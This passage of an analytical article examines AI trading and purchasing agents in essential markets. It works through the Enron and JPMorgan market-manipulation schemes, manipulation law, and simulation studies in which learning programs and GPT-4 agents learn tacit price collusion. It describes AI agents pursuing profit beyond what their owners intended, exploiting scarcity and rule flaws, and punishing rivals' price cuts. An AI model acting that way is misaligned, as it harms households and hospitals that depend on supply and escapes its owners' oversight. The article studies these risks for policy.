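# AI agents in trade, logistics and finance, and the essential systems that depend on them

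## How power, food, medicine and money depend on markets, and where AI agents now act

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal, such as buying, selling or ordering, without a person approving each step. Companies are starting to use these agents in the markets that supply people with electricity, food, medicine and money. Those markets mostly work because people earn a living by keeping others supplied, and software that forecasts demand better or wastes less stock should help. But sometimes a seller earns more by supplying less, or a buyer does better by leaving others short. In those cases, an agent that pursues profit, cheap supply or fast delivery could cut people off from things they need, even if nobody asked it to.

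Those conditions depend more on the market than on the software. A household or a hospital has an *infrastructure dependency* when it can meet a need only through a particular network, supplier or market, with no substitute in the time available. For example, a family may be able to install solar panels by next summer, but not in time to replace grid power this evening.

Dependency has three sources. The first is *inelastic demand*, which barely falls when the price rises because people cannot do without the good. Economists measure elasticity by dividing the percentage change in the quantity bought by the percentage change in price. At an elasticity of −0.05, doubling the price cuts purchases by only about 5%. The second source is a lack of storage, which means that a surplus in the morning cannot cover a shortage in the evening. The third is a small number of suppliers, which leaves buyers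 with few or no alternatives. A market with only one of these features is usually fairly safe. People have to eat, for instance, but grain keeps for months and many farms grow it, so a farmer who holds back a harvest to raise the price mostly just loses the sale.

Electricity often has all three. Many households pay a fixed tariff and never see the hourly price, grids can store only a small part of what they deliver, and on some evenings only a limited set of plants can run. Germany's energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2025), found that wholesale prices rose unusually high during two spells with hardly any wind or sun (*Dunkelflaute*) in November and December 2024, when almost every plant that could run on demand was running.

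Hospitals cannot stockpile technetium-99m, the radioactive tracer used in many bone and heart scans, because it loses half its activity every six hours. Only a handful of reactors produce its parent isotope, and cardiologists are unlikely to cancel scans if the tracer's price rises.

Payments have the same structure. A shopper needs a payment to go through within seconds, over whichever networks the shop accepts. Cash is the stock that people can hold in case payments fail, but many no longer carry any. Payment firms also depend on other companies. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that the top three cloud providers serve more than 80% of the financial firms it surveyed.

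### The supplier that a market cannot do without

Competition does not always restrain a supplier. A *pivotal supplier*, which may be small, is one whose output the market needs to meet demand, even when all the other suppliers produce as much as they can.

Suppose that customers need 100 megawatts (MW) in a given hour. Three plants with different owners can offer 50, 40 and 20 MW, which makes 110, so there is enough for everyone. Without the smallest plant, though, only 90 MW remain. The grid has to get the last 10 MW from that plant, and its owner can name the price for them. The same subtraction works for the other two plants, and for a quieter hour in which customers need only 85 MW:

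| Plant | Output of the other two | Shortfall without it, demand 100 MW | Shortfall without it, demand 85 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 60 MW | 40 MW | 25 MW |
| 40 MW | 70 MW | 30 MW | 15 MW |
| 20 MW | 90 MW | 10 MW | none |

In the quieter hour, buyers can do without the smallest plant, so it sells nothing if its owner asks too much. Buyers need each of the two larger plants in both hours.

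Suppose the smallest plant costs 20 euros per megawatt-hour (MWh) to run and the market's rules cap the price at 4,000. If the owner offers everything cheaply and the price settles at 30, the plant sells 20 MW for the hour and makes 20 × (30 − 20) = 200 euros. If the owner asks for 4,000, the rivals' 90 MW sell first and the plant sells only the remaining 10 MW, but it makes 10 × (4,000 − 20) = 39,800 euros, which is 199 times the profit from half the output. If the highest accepted offer sets the price for all sellers, as it does in many wholesale power auctions, the customers' bill for the hour rises from 3,000 euros to 400,000, and 360,000 of that goes to the two rivals, who have done nothing unusual.

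The owner cannot always know in advance which hours will be short, but a wrong guess forfeits only 200 euros, while a right one brings in 39,800. If the price would otherwise be 30 all year, asking for the cap in every hour pays better than the cheap offer once the plant is pivotal in more than about one hour in 200.

The owner's power over the price depends on a margin of 10 MW. The owner would lose that power if customers could cut their use by a tenth, or if a battery, another plant or an import cable could supply 10 MW for the hour. Economists call the ability to move a price profitably *market power*. In this example, the smallest plant has plenty of market power in one hour and none in the next, although its share of total capacity stays at 18%.

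Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, counts the hours in a year when the country could not have met its electricity demand without a given company's plants. It treats a figure above 5%, or about 438 hours, as a sign of dominance. *Marktmacht großer Stromerzeuger deutlich gestiegen* (Pappelbaum, 2026) explains that market share is a poor guide because a company with a fairly small share can at times have considerable influence on the price. When the Bundeskartellamt (2024) published its results for the year to April 2024, its president, Andreas Mundt, spoke of continuing "structural market power" in the sector.

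A year later, the market power of RWE, LEAG and EnBW had risen significantly. In its summary of the next edition, which runs to April 2025, the legal news service Mondaq attributes the rise mainly to plant closures and the end of a scheme that had brought reserve plants back into service. RWE was well above the 5% line, LEAG was also above it and EnBW was close to it, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Cartel office warns of increasing concentration of power*. The cartel office also saw growing supply risks and more reliance on imports, according to Reuters' *Growing clout of top suppliers poses risks to German power market*.

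None of this shows that anyone abused the position. The Bundesnetzagentur and the Bundeskartellamt jointly examined the price peaks of late 2024 and found no sign of manipulation, though they left some matters open for further study. A large part of the reason is that plant owners had hardly any idle capacity to hold back during Germany's dark weeks, unlike the owner in the worked example, who leaves 10 MW idle. The lack of idle capacity points to a real shortage, in which a high price is useful because it gives everyone with a spare generator a reason to switch it on.

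### Three kinds of trading software

Software was placing bids and orders long before people talked about AI agents, and the word "algorithm" now covers programs that work in quite different ways.

The oldest kind of trading program follows rules that a programmer wrote. One rule might be to offer the plant's output at cost plus 5 euros, and at 4,000 euros whenever forecast demand exceeds 90 MW. Many firms now feed their rules with forecasts from classical machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in past examples, but the programmer still sets the strategy. If the strategy exploits a shortage, somebody wrote or approved that behaviour, and an investigator can find it in the code. Such a program trades automatically, but it is not an AI agent as long as people have fixed its responses in advance.

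In *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and error, the programmer specifies only the reward, such as the day's profit. The program tries different bids and repeats those that earned more. If such a program made the plant's bids, it would occasionally try an offer of 4,000. In most hours that would earn nothing, but in a few it would earn 39,800 euros instead of 200. Over thousands of simulated hours, the program would learn to bid closer to the cap whenever the signs suggested a tight evening, without being told what a pivotal supplier is. This is a deduction from the arithmetic, not a record of a live case. There appears to be no public count of reinforcement-learning bidders in working power markets, so it is hard to say how common they are.

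Language-model agents are the newest kind. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes them as a large language model inside a loop. The model plans a step, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. Chess engines and self-driving cars also run in loops, but the report says language-model agents differ because they are general-purpose. The owner gives the agent a goal in ordinary words, and depending on its tools, the same agent might read a weather forecast, write to a supplier and place an order.

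It is also less dependable than the older programs. Reid and colleagues say it invents answers, loses track during long tasks and is sensitive to small changes in wording. They also say these agents do best where a program can check the result quickly, which is why they are more advanced in software engineering than in law or long-range planning. If they are right, we should expect agents to be unevenly skilled in commerce too. An agent can check a purchase price or a delivery time at once, but it has no comparable way to check whether a hospital across the country can manage without the goods the agent has just bought.

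### Where companies use agents in 2026

Finance has by far the best figures on the use of AI agents. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms, about "agentic AI", by which it means systems that break a goal into sub-tasks, use tools and data, and revise their approach as results come in. Of the financial firms, 52% had adopted it in some form: 29% were only running pilots and 23% had gone further. Adoption was higher among young technology-based firms (fintechs), at 57%, than among traditional institutions, at 45%.

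The Cambridge researchers also cite a survey by the chipmaker Nvidia in which 21% of financial institutions had agents in production. Nvidia has an obvious interest in high numbers, but the two results are close, so between a fifth and a quarter seems a reasonable estimate of real deployment among firms that answer such surveys. The share among all firms is probably lower. The respondents reported on their own companies, and the Cambridge researchers note, when discussing profits, that respondents were likely to be the people who champion AI there.

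Few of these agents trade on their own. About 40% of fintechs and 42% of traditional institutions use or are piloting AI of any kind for trading and portfolio analysis, and four of the five most common uses of AI are back-office work such as writing software. In the June draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found little evidence that firms use generative AI for fully autonomous trading. But firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare orders. Large systematic trading firms were using classical machine learning well before these agents.

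AI is further along in payments than in trading, in at least one respect. Among fintechs, 62% use or are piloting AI to monitor payments, compared with 41% of traditional institutions. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank whose agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to stop them. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year. Human analysts approve each rule before it takes effect, but the rules determine whose cards are declined, so the agent's output already affects who can pay.

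Agents that shop on a customer's behalf are at an earlier stage. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* lists partnerships announced by Visa, Mastercard, Google, Amazon and others, and two working groups on standards for payments by agents, but gives no usage figures. It also reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology distinguish between agents supplied by the shopping platform and agents that customers bring themselves. The platform's agent may favour the platform's interests, and most customers would not notice. This makes it harder to say what an agent's "owner" wanted, since a customer may rely on an agent whose goal was set by a company.

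Official sources show that algorithmic trading of electricity has grown, but not what share of trading it accounts for. The European Union's energy regulator, ACER (2026), continued its series on algorithmic trading in the August issue of its quarterly bulletin on market abuse because of strong reader interest. The Dutch consumer and markets authority, ACM, reported the growth in *Use of algorithmic trading on the energy market has increased strongly*. "Algorithmic" covers everything from fixed rules to learning systems, so we can infer little from this growth about AI agents in particular.

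The evidence on purchasing comes from practitioners. *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* (Zhang, 2026), written by a product manager for supply-chain professionals, reports that software that used to recommend purchases now sometimes makes them. Zhang describes systems that trigger restocking orders, choose suppliers within limits, reserve stock and in some cases authorise payment. In one of her hypothetical cases, an ordering system keeps buying during a brief price spike, slightly above the usual thresholds but within its programmed tolerance, and the invoices differ by 12% from what the company expected. No person decided to buy during a shortage, and the buyer and supplier then argue over whether the system had the authority to do so. Zhang gives no adoption figures, and there do not seem to be official ones for purchasing. The evidence on freight is even thinner, with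 no official count of agents that book lorries, ships or warehouse space.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, the market conditions and the new software give rise to an argument that one can set out in steps:

1. Agents given a commercial goal find strategies that their owners did not choose.
2. Some of these strategies profit from scarcity in essentials.
3. The agents act faster, or in greater numbers, than safeguards can answer.
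4. The law does not forbid the conduct, or does not catch it.

The conclusion is that people could lose access to essentials although nobody intended it.

The second premise is the easiest to accept because the 20 MW plant already illustrates it without any AI. Human traders also knowingly exploited scarcity in the California electricity crisis of 2000–01. The first and third premises cover most of what AI agents would add.

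On the first, financial regulators have warned of the risk but have not measured it. According to the board's final guidance, as quoted in CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also reports a warning that highly autonomous systems may act "outside intended boundaries" and disrupt the systems they connect to. A fair objection to the premise is that an owner who sees an agent's profits jump on windless evenings, and leaves it running, has by then chosen the strategy. The premise holds most clearly early on, or when nobody is monitoring the agent.

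The board also gives the third premise some support. In its June draft, it wrote that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed" (quoted in Reuters, 2026). Regulators are also behind firms in using the technology themselves, with 28% of regulators in the Cambridge survey adopting agentic AI, against 52% of the industry. Reid and colleagues add that when agents from different organisations deal with one another, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. However, essential systems have defences that do not depend on anyone reacting quickly. A price cap applies immediately, and reserve plants kept Germany's power supply secure throughout its dark weeks. Speed also matters less where goods travel by ship.

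Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the market and the country, so it can't be judged without looking at the rules in each case.

The premises must also all be true of the same market at the same time. It does not follow that an agent will exploit the German grid just because an agent misbehaved in a simulated shop and German power companies are often indispensable.

A high price does not by itself cut off supply. In the worked example, customers still receive their full 100 MW, but their bill is 133 times larger than it would have been. People lose access only if something further happens: a clinic's budget runs out, an electricity retailer that promised a fixed tariff goes bankrupt, or a purchasing agent takes the last of a stock that another hospital needed. The last of these can happen even without a high price.

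## Fair trading, exploitation and manipulation

When buyers have no substitute, some of a trader's profit from them comes from useful work, and the law forbids only part of the rest. Almost any large profit in such a market can look like abuse, so we need to distinguish four things to judge what an AI agent does there.

*Arbitrage* is buying a good where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. If power costs 30 euros per MWh in one region and 80 in the next, a trader who sends power across earns the difference, narrows the price gap and supplies the region that needs power more.

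A *scarcity price* is a high price at a time when suppliers are already offering everything they can, as seems to have happened in Germany in late 2024.

*Exploiting a flaw in the rules* means collecting a payment that the market's rules grant without delivering what the payment is for. A trader can do this without breaking any written rule or lying.

*Manipulation* is conduct that the law forbids because it creates a false price or a false picture of supply or demand. A trader who reports sales that never happened is manipulating the market.

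Some conduct is hard to classify. In the earlier example, the owner of the 20 MW plant leaves half of it idle, so the resulting price isn't purely a scarcity price. But the owner has openly asked for a price that the rules allow. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on the wording of the law.

### What the law counts as manipulation

Two European laws matter here. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation, covers financial instruments and related commodity contracts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1227/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), known as REMIT, covers wholesale electricity, gas and hydrogen. Under both, a trade, an order or any other behaviour is manipulation if it does one of the following:

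- gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price;
- holds a price at an artificial level, or is likely to;
- uses a fictitious device or another form of deception that affects the price (Market Abuse Regulation) or is likely to mislead the market (REMIT).

A regulator does not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead for the first two. Traders can defend themselves by showing that they had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice, although REMIT offers this defence only for artificial prices. Intention matters more when a scheme fails, because REMIT defines *attempted* manipulation as acting "with the intention of" producing one of these results. The Market Abuse Regulation also explicitly treats algorithmic trading as manipulation when, for example, a program's orders overload a trading venue or send false signals.

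American law on energy market manipulation is based on fraud. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition of energy market manipulation* (2015) forbids any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in wholesale power trading, and defines those words as securities law does. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power in the United States, issued a detailed rule implementing the ban in 2006. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), a breach has three elements: a fraudulent scheme, false statement or deceptive conduct; *scienter*, or a guilty state of mind; and a connection to a sale of electricity that FERC regulates. The trader's state of mind is therefore part of the offence in the United States, whereas in Europe it is mainly relevant to the defence.

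The American rule against market manipulation came out of the California crisis. FERC (2020) acknowledges that, at the time, neither the statutes it administered nor its own rules explicitly banned manipulation or defined it.

### How California's market was built

California opened its wholesale electricity market in 1998. Three large utilities bought about 78% of the state's power there and sold it on to homes and businesses. *Market Manipulation in California's Electricity Markets* (Kleit, 2017), a draft book chapter, describes two features that proved disastrous together. The state fixed the retail price, so most customers had no reason to use less when wholesale power became expensive. It also made the utilities buy their power a day ahead or on the day itself, so they could not protect themselves with long-term contracts.

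This worked for two years. Then, in 2000, a drought cut the supply of hydroelectric power, a pipeline fire limited gas deliveries, wildfires destroyed transmission lines and pollution permits ran short. Investment in new power stations had also been low for a decade. Kleit reproduces the grid operator's average wholesale prices, which include the cost of reserve services:

| Period | Average price per MWh |
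|---|---|
| 1999 | $33 |
| April 2000 | $32 |
| June 2000 | $167 |
| August 2000 | $180 |
| December 2000 | $265 |
| February 2001 | $229 |
| May 2001 | $181 |
| September 2001 | $51 |

Blackouts hit 97,000 customers around San Francisco on 14 June 2000, several hundred thousand on 17 and 18 January 2001, 1.5 million on 19 and 20 March, and at least 167,000 on 7 and 8 May. Kleit notes that the blackouts were fairly rare and affected only a small part of the system at any one time, though people lived with the threat for almost a year.

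The high prices threatened supply because the utilities ran out of money. They were paying far more for power than they could charge their customers, and the governor refused to let them raise their rates. Generators began to doubt that the utilities would pay and asked for even higher prices to cover the risk. By the time the largest utility, Pacific Gas & Electric, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, the state was buying power itself.

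### How Enron got paid for relieving nothing

Enron, an energy trading company that controlled less than a tenth of California's generating capacity, made money from the market's rules as well as from selling power. Under one rule, when companies planned to send more power down a line than it could carry, the grid operator paid others to schedule power in the opposite direction to relieve the congestion.

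Enron's traders called one of their schemes Death Star. In an example with invented figures, the line from north to south is overbooked and the operator pays $50 per MWh for relief. Enron schedules 100 MW northwards through California to Oregon for an hour and collects $5,000. It also schedules 100 MW from Oregon back to the starting point, over lines outside the operator's territory, and pays $1,000 to use them. The two schedules cancel out, so no extra power flows and the line is as full as before, but Enron keeps $4,000.

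The operator saw only the part of the loop inside California. CBS News quoted a December 2000 memo in which Enron's lawyers wrote that the company was paid "without actually moving any energy or relieving any congestion". CorpWatch's *Internal Memos Connect Enron to California Energy Crisis* reports that a later memo questioned the first one's accuracy and whether some of the strategies were working.

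Death Star exploited a flaw in the rules, but it also depended on misleading the operator, which paid for relief that did not exist. The modern definitions rightly treat it as manipulation.

Another scheme, Ricochet, took advantage of a price cap. From the summer of 2000, the operator capped prices in its real-time market at levels between $250 and $750 per MWh. When it ran short, it paid whatever price was needed for emergency power from outside the state. Traders could therefore buy power in California, send it out of the state and sell it back as an import. This looked like ordinary buying low and selling high, but it added no power to California's supply.

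A third scheme is harder to judge. The utilities understated their needs in the day-ahead market to hold its price down, which left the operator short of power on the day. Enron overstated its demand so that it would have spare power to sell when the shortage came. Kleit, who discloses that he worked for Enron as an expert in the 1990s, argues that the utilities were the real manipulators and that Enron's response was arbitrage that reduced the damage. His argument has some force, since Enron did supply power when the grid needed it, but its schedules were still false. Timothy Belden, one of Enron's senior traders, admitted in his plea agreement that "as a result of these false schedules, we were able to manipulate prices" (Nix, Decker and Wolf, 2022, *Enron and the California Energy Crisis*). Belden and two colleagues pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud, and in June 2003 FERC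 withdrew Enron's permission to sell power at market prices.

### How much of the crisis was manipulation?

After a year-long investigation, FERC's staff found widespread manipulation, but their report, *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), named supply shortfalls and a "fatally flawed market design" as the root causes. The report adds that attempts at manipulation would have failed without those problems.

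The effect of the retail price freeze is the easiest to trace. The freeze kept demand from responding to wholesale prices and drained the utilities of cash, and it would have done both even if every trader had been honest. The International Energy Agency estimated that a 5% cut in demand would have halved the price in peak hours.

The cost of fuel also explains a lot. Kleit says the price of gas rose fourfold, and in a model he presents, that lifts the wholesale price of electricity from $50 to $140 per MWh even if every generator competes fairly. But the model takes the gas price as given, and traders had distorted that too. Five large companies admitted that employees had sent false figures to the trade publications that compiled gas price indices. Another company, Reliant, often bought and sold many times the gas it needed in quick bursts, which pushed up the price at a trading hub on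 the California border. FERC's staff calculated that this added $8.54 per million British thermal units (BTU) in December 2000 and $1.69 on average over nine months. A gas plant burns very roughly 10 million BTU per MWh, so Reliant's trading could have added about $85 to the cost of a megawatt-hour in December and $17 on average over the nine months. Plants elsewhere in the state may have paid less.

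Reliant's trading broke no rule, because the regulation it traded under did not explicitly prohibit it. But it may have affected prices more than some schemes that ended in guilty pleas.

The largest open question is why the power stations were out of service. Their owners may have shut them to raise the price, or the plants may have needed repairs after running too hard. Kleit describes the academic literature on this as "somewhat mixed". FERC's staff found that some sellers had inflated their bids, but left physical withholding to a separate inquiry. They also wrote that they could not calculate how much of the gas price came from scarcity alone. There is good evidence that manipulation made the shortage more expensive, but it is less clear how many of the blackouts it caused.

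### JPMorgan's bids

The JPMorgan case is a better test of the definitions because no general shortage complicated it. From September 2010 to November 2012, a subsidiary of the bank placed electricity-market bids for several gas-fired plants in California and the Midwest. The California plants were old and inefficient, and typically cost more to run than the day-ahead market price of $30 to $35 per MWh.

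When a grid operator orders a plant to run, it protects the plant's owner from losses. If the plant offers power at $50 and the market price is $30, the operator adds a *make-whole payment* of $20. In California, a plant could price its minimum output, the lowest level at which it ran reliably, at up to twice the estimated cost.

JPMorgan offered one plant's minimum output of 91 MWh for $8,199, or about $90 per MWh. For anything above that, it bid minus $30 per MWh, offering to pay the operator to take the power. If it offered another 109 MWh on those terms, the full 200 MWh would cost $8,199 − $3,270 = $4,929, or just under $25 per MWh. The operator's software would have scheduled the plant because of this low average price. The next day, JPMorgan usually bought back the extra output and ran the plant at its minimum, for which the operator owed it the full $90 per MWh.

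FERC's order gives one plant's accounts for 22 September 2010. The plant earned $71,962 in the market and cost $106,567 to run, a loss of $34,605. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned this loss into a profit of $125,382.

In other bids, JPMorgan took advantage of the fact that a power station cannot stop instantly. It bid very low for the last hours of one day and $999 for the first two hours of the next. Because the software had already scheduled the plant to run until midnight, JPMorgan had to be paid $999 while the plant slowed down, when the market price was about $12.

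One of the 12 strategies affected the stability of the grid. JPMorgan sold balancing services cheaply, then priced its energy so high that the software cut its plants' output too far for them to provide those services. Dispatchers had to order the plants back up by hand, at $999 per MWh.

The grid operator noticed the bidding in January 2011 and got the rules tightened, but JPMorgan "persisted in testing market rules", according to California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013). Ten of the 12 strategies began after FERC started investigating.

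In July 2013, JPMorgan agreed to pay a civil penalty of $285 million and give up $125 million in profits, $410 million in total. Of the $125 million, $124 million went to California's ratepayers and $1 million to those in the Midwest. The bank admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. Because it settled, no court ruled on whether FERC was right.

The bids were not arbitrage, since the plants lost money at market prices, and $30 is not a scarcity price. JPMorgan's best defence was that it had only exploited a flaw. Lawyers made a similar point in JD Supra's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices*, writing that the bids appeared consistent with the operator's rules and that the compensation formulas were entirely objective. FERC's enforcement staff replied, in effect, that conduct can deceive without a false statement. They concluded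 that the bids "falsely appeared economic" to the market software and that JPMorgan had designed them to trigger the payments. When the market monitor asked about the bids, the bank's staff did not mention the payments.

### If a program found the same bids

If a reinforcement-learning program rewarded for the day's profit had found the same bids, there would have been no plan, no spreadsheet of future profits and no misleading phone call. An industry representative quoted by CorpWatch defended Enron's traders by saying they "were probing different spots to see what worked", which is also a fair description of reinforcement learning.

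The program might take a while to find such a strategy, because a live market holds only one day-ahead auction per day. Failed experiments are also expensive, and one of JPMorgan's lost $139,000 in a day. Training in a simulated market would make the search much faster, if the simulation included the compensation rules.

In Europe, the program's bids would probably be manipulation from the first day. FERC's staff found that JPMorgan's low bids displaced other plants and changed market prices, and REMIT covers such effects regardless of the trader's intent. The owner could try to show legitimate reasons for the bids, but saying that the program found them profitable is unlikely to be enough. A bid that failed to have such effects would be harder to bring under REMIT, because attempted manipulation requires intent.

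In the United States, I expect the same bids would at first be treated as exploitation of a flaw, because no person would have a guilty state of mind. They would come closer to manipulation if the owner learned where the money was coming from and left the program running. JPMorgan received daily reports on what its plants had sold and at what price, so an attentive owner would soon find out.

The argument for judging conduct by its effect is that customers pay the same amount whether or not anyone planned the harm. A test based on purpose also rewards firms for checking only how much their agents earn, because studying how the agents earn it can give a firm knowledge that makes it liable.

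But effects can be hard to measure. To call a price artificial, a regulator must estimate what it would otherwise have been, and FERC's staff could not do this for Californian gas. A strict test might also deter honest sellers when supply is most needed, because an honest offer during a shortage can raise the price as much as a dishonest one.

Supporters of a purpose test can add that whether a bid is innocent may depend on why someone made it. A plant that is expensive to shut down may have a good reason to offer power at a price below zero for a few hours. It also seems unfair to punish a company for following published rules when the people who wrote them could have fixed the flaw in them.

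I think regulators should consider the effect of conduct when deciding when to stop it and return the money, and its purpose when deciding whether to punish. American regulators already partly do this. FERC's staff noted in 2003 that they could find a rate unjust without proving intent. In 2011 and 2012, grid operators made four emergency requests for rule changes to stop JPMorgan's bidding, and FERC approved each one long before it settled the question of fraud. California's operator also had a rule that when the grid could not do without a plant, the plant was paid the market rate, whatever it had bid. According to the operator, that rule avoided $227 million in excess costs in 2012, almost all of it from JPMorgan's plants. That is more than the settlement returned to customers.

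European law already has a standard that would allow punishment of owners who avoid finding out what their trading programs are doing. A person who spreads false information about a market is liable if they "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false. Applied to trading programs, the same standard would treat an owner who ignored months of unexplained profits much like one who had read the reports on the program's trading.

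## Learning agents that keep prices high without an agreement

Enron and JPMorgan worked out their schemes alone, but rivals can also keep prices high together without talking to one another. In *tacit collusion*, sellers do this by responding to one another, without any agreement. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so this conduct is hard to stop even when people do it. Learning software could make it more common, because a program can learn by trial and error that cutting its price does not raise its profit.

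### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose two companies sell the same good, and each earns 50 euros a day while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it takes many of its rival's customers and earns 80 euros that day. The rival then cuts its price too, and from the next day each earns 20 euros a day, the profit under ordinary competition.

The undercutter gains 30 euros once and loses 30 euros on every later day. Whether undercutting is worthwhile depends on how much weight the agent gives to later profits. Economists describe this with a *discount factor*, δ, the value today of one euro of profit earned the next day. The later losses are worth 30 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) today, which equals 30 × δ ÷ (1 − δ). At δ = 0.5 they come to 30 euros and cancel the gain. If δ is higher, undercutting loses money.

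The same reasoning gives a general condition. The high price holds if, for every seller,

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) ÷ (deviation profit − competitive profit),

where the deviation profit is what a seller earns on the day it undercuts. In the example, this is (80 − 50) ÷ (80 − 20) = 0.5. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the condition for two sellers who never go back to the high price after a cut. They also show that the required δ rises with the price the sellers are trying to hold, because a higher price leaves more for an undercutter to gain.

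When software sets a new price every day, the wait for later profits is rarely an obstacle to keeping prices high. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a euro tomorrow is worth 99.99% of a euro today. The owner only has to give the program a goal that includes profits beyond the current day.

Noticing price cuts is harder. If the rival notices a cut only half the time, the required discount factor in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.67, according to Keppo and colleagues' formula for this case. If the rival never notices, no discount factor is high enough. Wholesale electricity markets publish their prices after every auction and often have few sellers, so they come closer to the conditions for tacit collusion than most markets.

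The theory explains why a high price can last, but not how sellers reach it without communicating. Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple software can do this. They used *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and increasingly chooses the most profitable one. When two of these programs competed in a simulated market, they learned, without being instructed to, to charge high prices, answer a price cut with cuts of their own and then return to the high price.

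### Four power plants on a small grid

Only a handful of studies have examined whether the same could happen with electricity. One of the newest, *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026), simulated a grid with four generators of 35 to 42 MW each and seven nodes, the points where power enters or leaves the network. Customers at each node used a fixed amount of power, whatever it cost. In every round, the generators submitted offers, the grid operator's software found the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading the lines, and each node got its own price.

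A reinforcement-learning program made each generator's offers. It chose a single number that set how steeply the offer rose above the plant's true cost as output increased. After each round it received its own output and profit and the prices at all seven nodes, but not its rivals' offers. It weighted profit in the next round at 99% of profit in the current one, far above the 50% in the example.

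The experiment tested 18 settings, covering every combination of three conditions. The lines were either limited or unlimited. Total demand was 66, 85 or 96 MW. The plants' running costs were either all 20 euros per MWh, moderately different (10 to 30 euros) or very different (1 to 40 euros). In each setting, the programs trained for 100,000 rounds, starting with random offers and experimenting less as training went on. The results come from the last 10,000 rounds, by which time the programs had stopped experimenting.

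Seredyński and Tsaousoglou measured prices with a markup:

markup = (observed price − competitive price) ÷ competitive price,

where the competitive price is what the market would have paid if every generator had offered power at its true cost. If the competitive price is 20 euros and the observed price is 50, the markup is 1.5, or 150%.

When the lines had unlimited capacity, markups were modest and followed no clear pattern. When capacity was limited, markups were much higher, and they rose with demand and fell as the differences between the plants' costs grew. The test for a pivotal supplier helps explain why. The four plants can produce 157 MW, and the three smallest can produce 115 MW, which is more than the highest demand of 96 MW, so no plant is pivotal if power can flow freely. But when a line is full, customers behind it may depend on one plant even while plants elsewhere are idle.

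A high markup may therefore reflect market power rather than collusion. To tell the two apart, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou picked three settings with limited lines and ran three tests on each:

1. They forced one generator to go for the highest immediate profit. Under collusion, its rivals should cut their offers until it suffers, then go back up.
2. They retrained the programs with hardly any memory and hardly any weight on future profits. Prices that rest on the threat of punishment should then fall.
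3. They let the generators take turns choosing whatever paid best at that moment. Under collusion, the first to switch should gain at first and later earn less than before.

| Setting, all with limited lines | Did rivals punish the forced deviation? | Without memory and foresight | When all chase immediate profit | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, very different costs | Yes | Punishment disappears | Early gains, then lower profits | Consistent with collusion |
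| Low demand, moderately different costs | Yes, though one rival barely reacted | Punishment disappears | Early gains, then lower profits | Consistent with collusion |
| Medium demand, very different costs | No | Still no punishment | No such pattern | Market power |

The most important result came from the second test, in which removing memory and foresight ended the punishments but did not reliably lower the offers, some of which even rose. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou had described a fall in prices after this change as the expected sign of collusion, but then counted the disappearance of the punishments as support for it. That disappearance is reasonable evidence that the programs had learned to punish, but much weaker evidence that punishment was keeping prices up. The researchers themselves attribute the high offers partly to the limits of the grid. Markups also grew with demand, and both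 settings that fit collusion had low demand, so the highest prices in the experiment arose in other settings.

This affects which remedy would work. A regulator who believes that threats keep prices high might delay the publication of prices so that rivals notice cuts later, or forbid programs that remember how others responded. In this experiment, such a rule could have ended the punishments and left offers about as high as before. A stronger line or a battery behind the bottleneck would directly reduce the plant's power over the price. So would a rule like California's for plants that the grid cannot do without, and none of these measures requires proof of collusion.

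The result may not carry over directly to a real grid. The researchers chose the three settings because they looked suspicious, so "two out of three" doesn't measure how often collusion would occur. Demand, costs and lines also stayed the same for all 100,000 rounds in a setting, which gave the programs unusually stable conditions for learning a routine. Real demand isn't completely fixed either, since factories and batteries can respond to a high price.

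Training was also centralised. While the programs were learning, the part of each one that judged how good an offer had been could use information from the whole market. The finished programs made their offers separately, but real competitors would not normally share data to train their software, and doing so might itself be evidence of an agreement.

Learning also takes a long time. At one round an hour, 100,000 rounds take more than 11 years. A company could train its program in a simulator instead, but it would have to simulate its rivals too. A program that has learned to keep prices high with simulated rivals may not be able to do so with real ones.

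### Language models as price-setters

Language models weaken the objection about training time because they already have general knowledge of business and need no practice in the particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes. The firms could not communicate. The instructions were to pursue long-run profit, and they did not mention cooperation, retaliation or that the competitor was a computer program.

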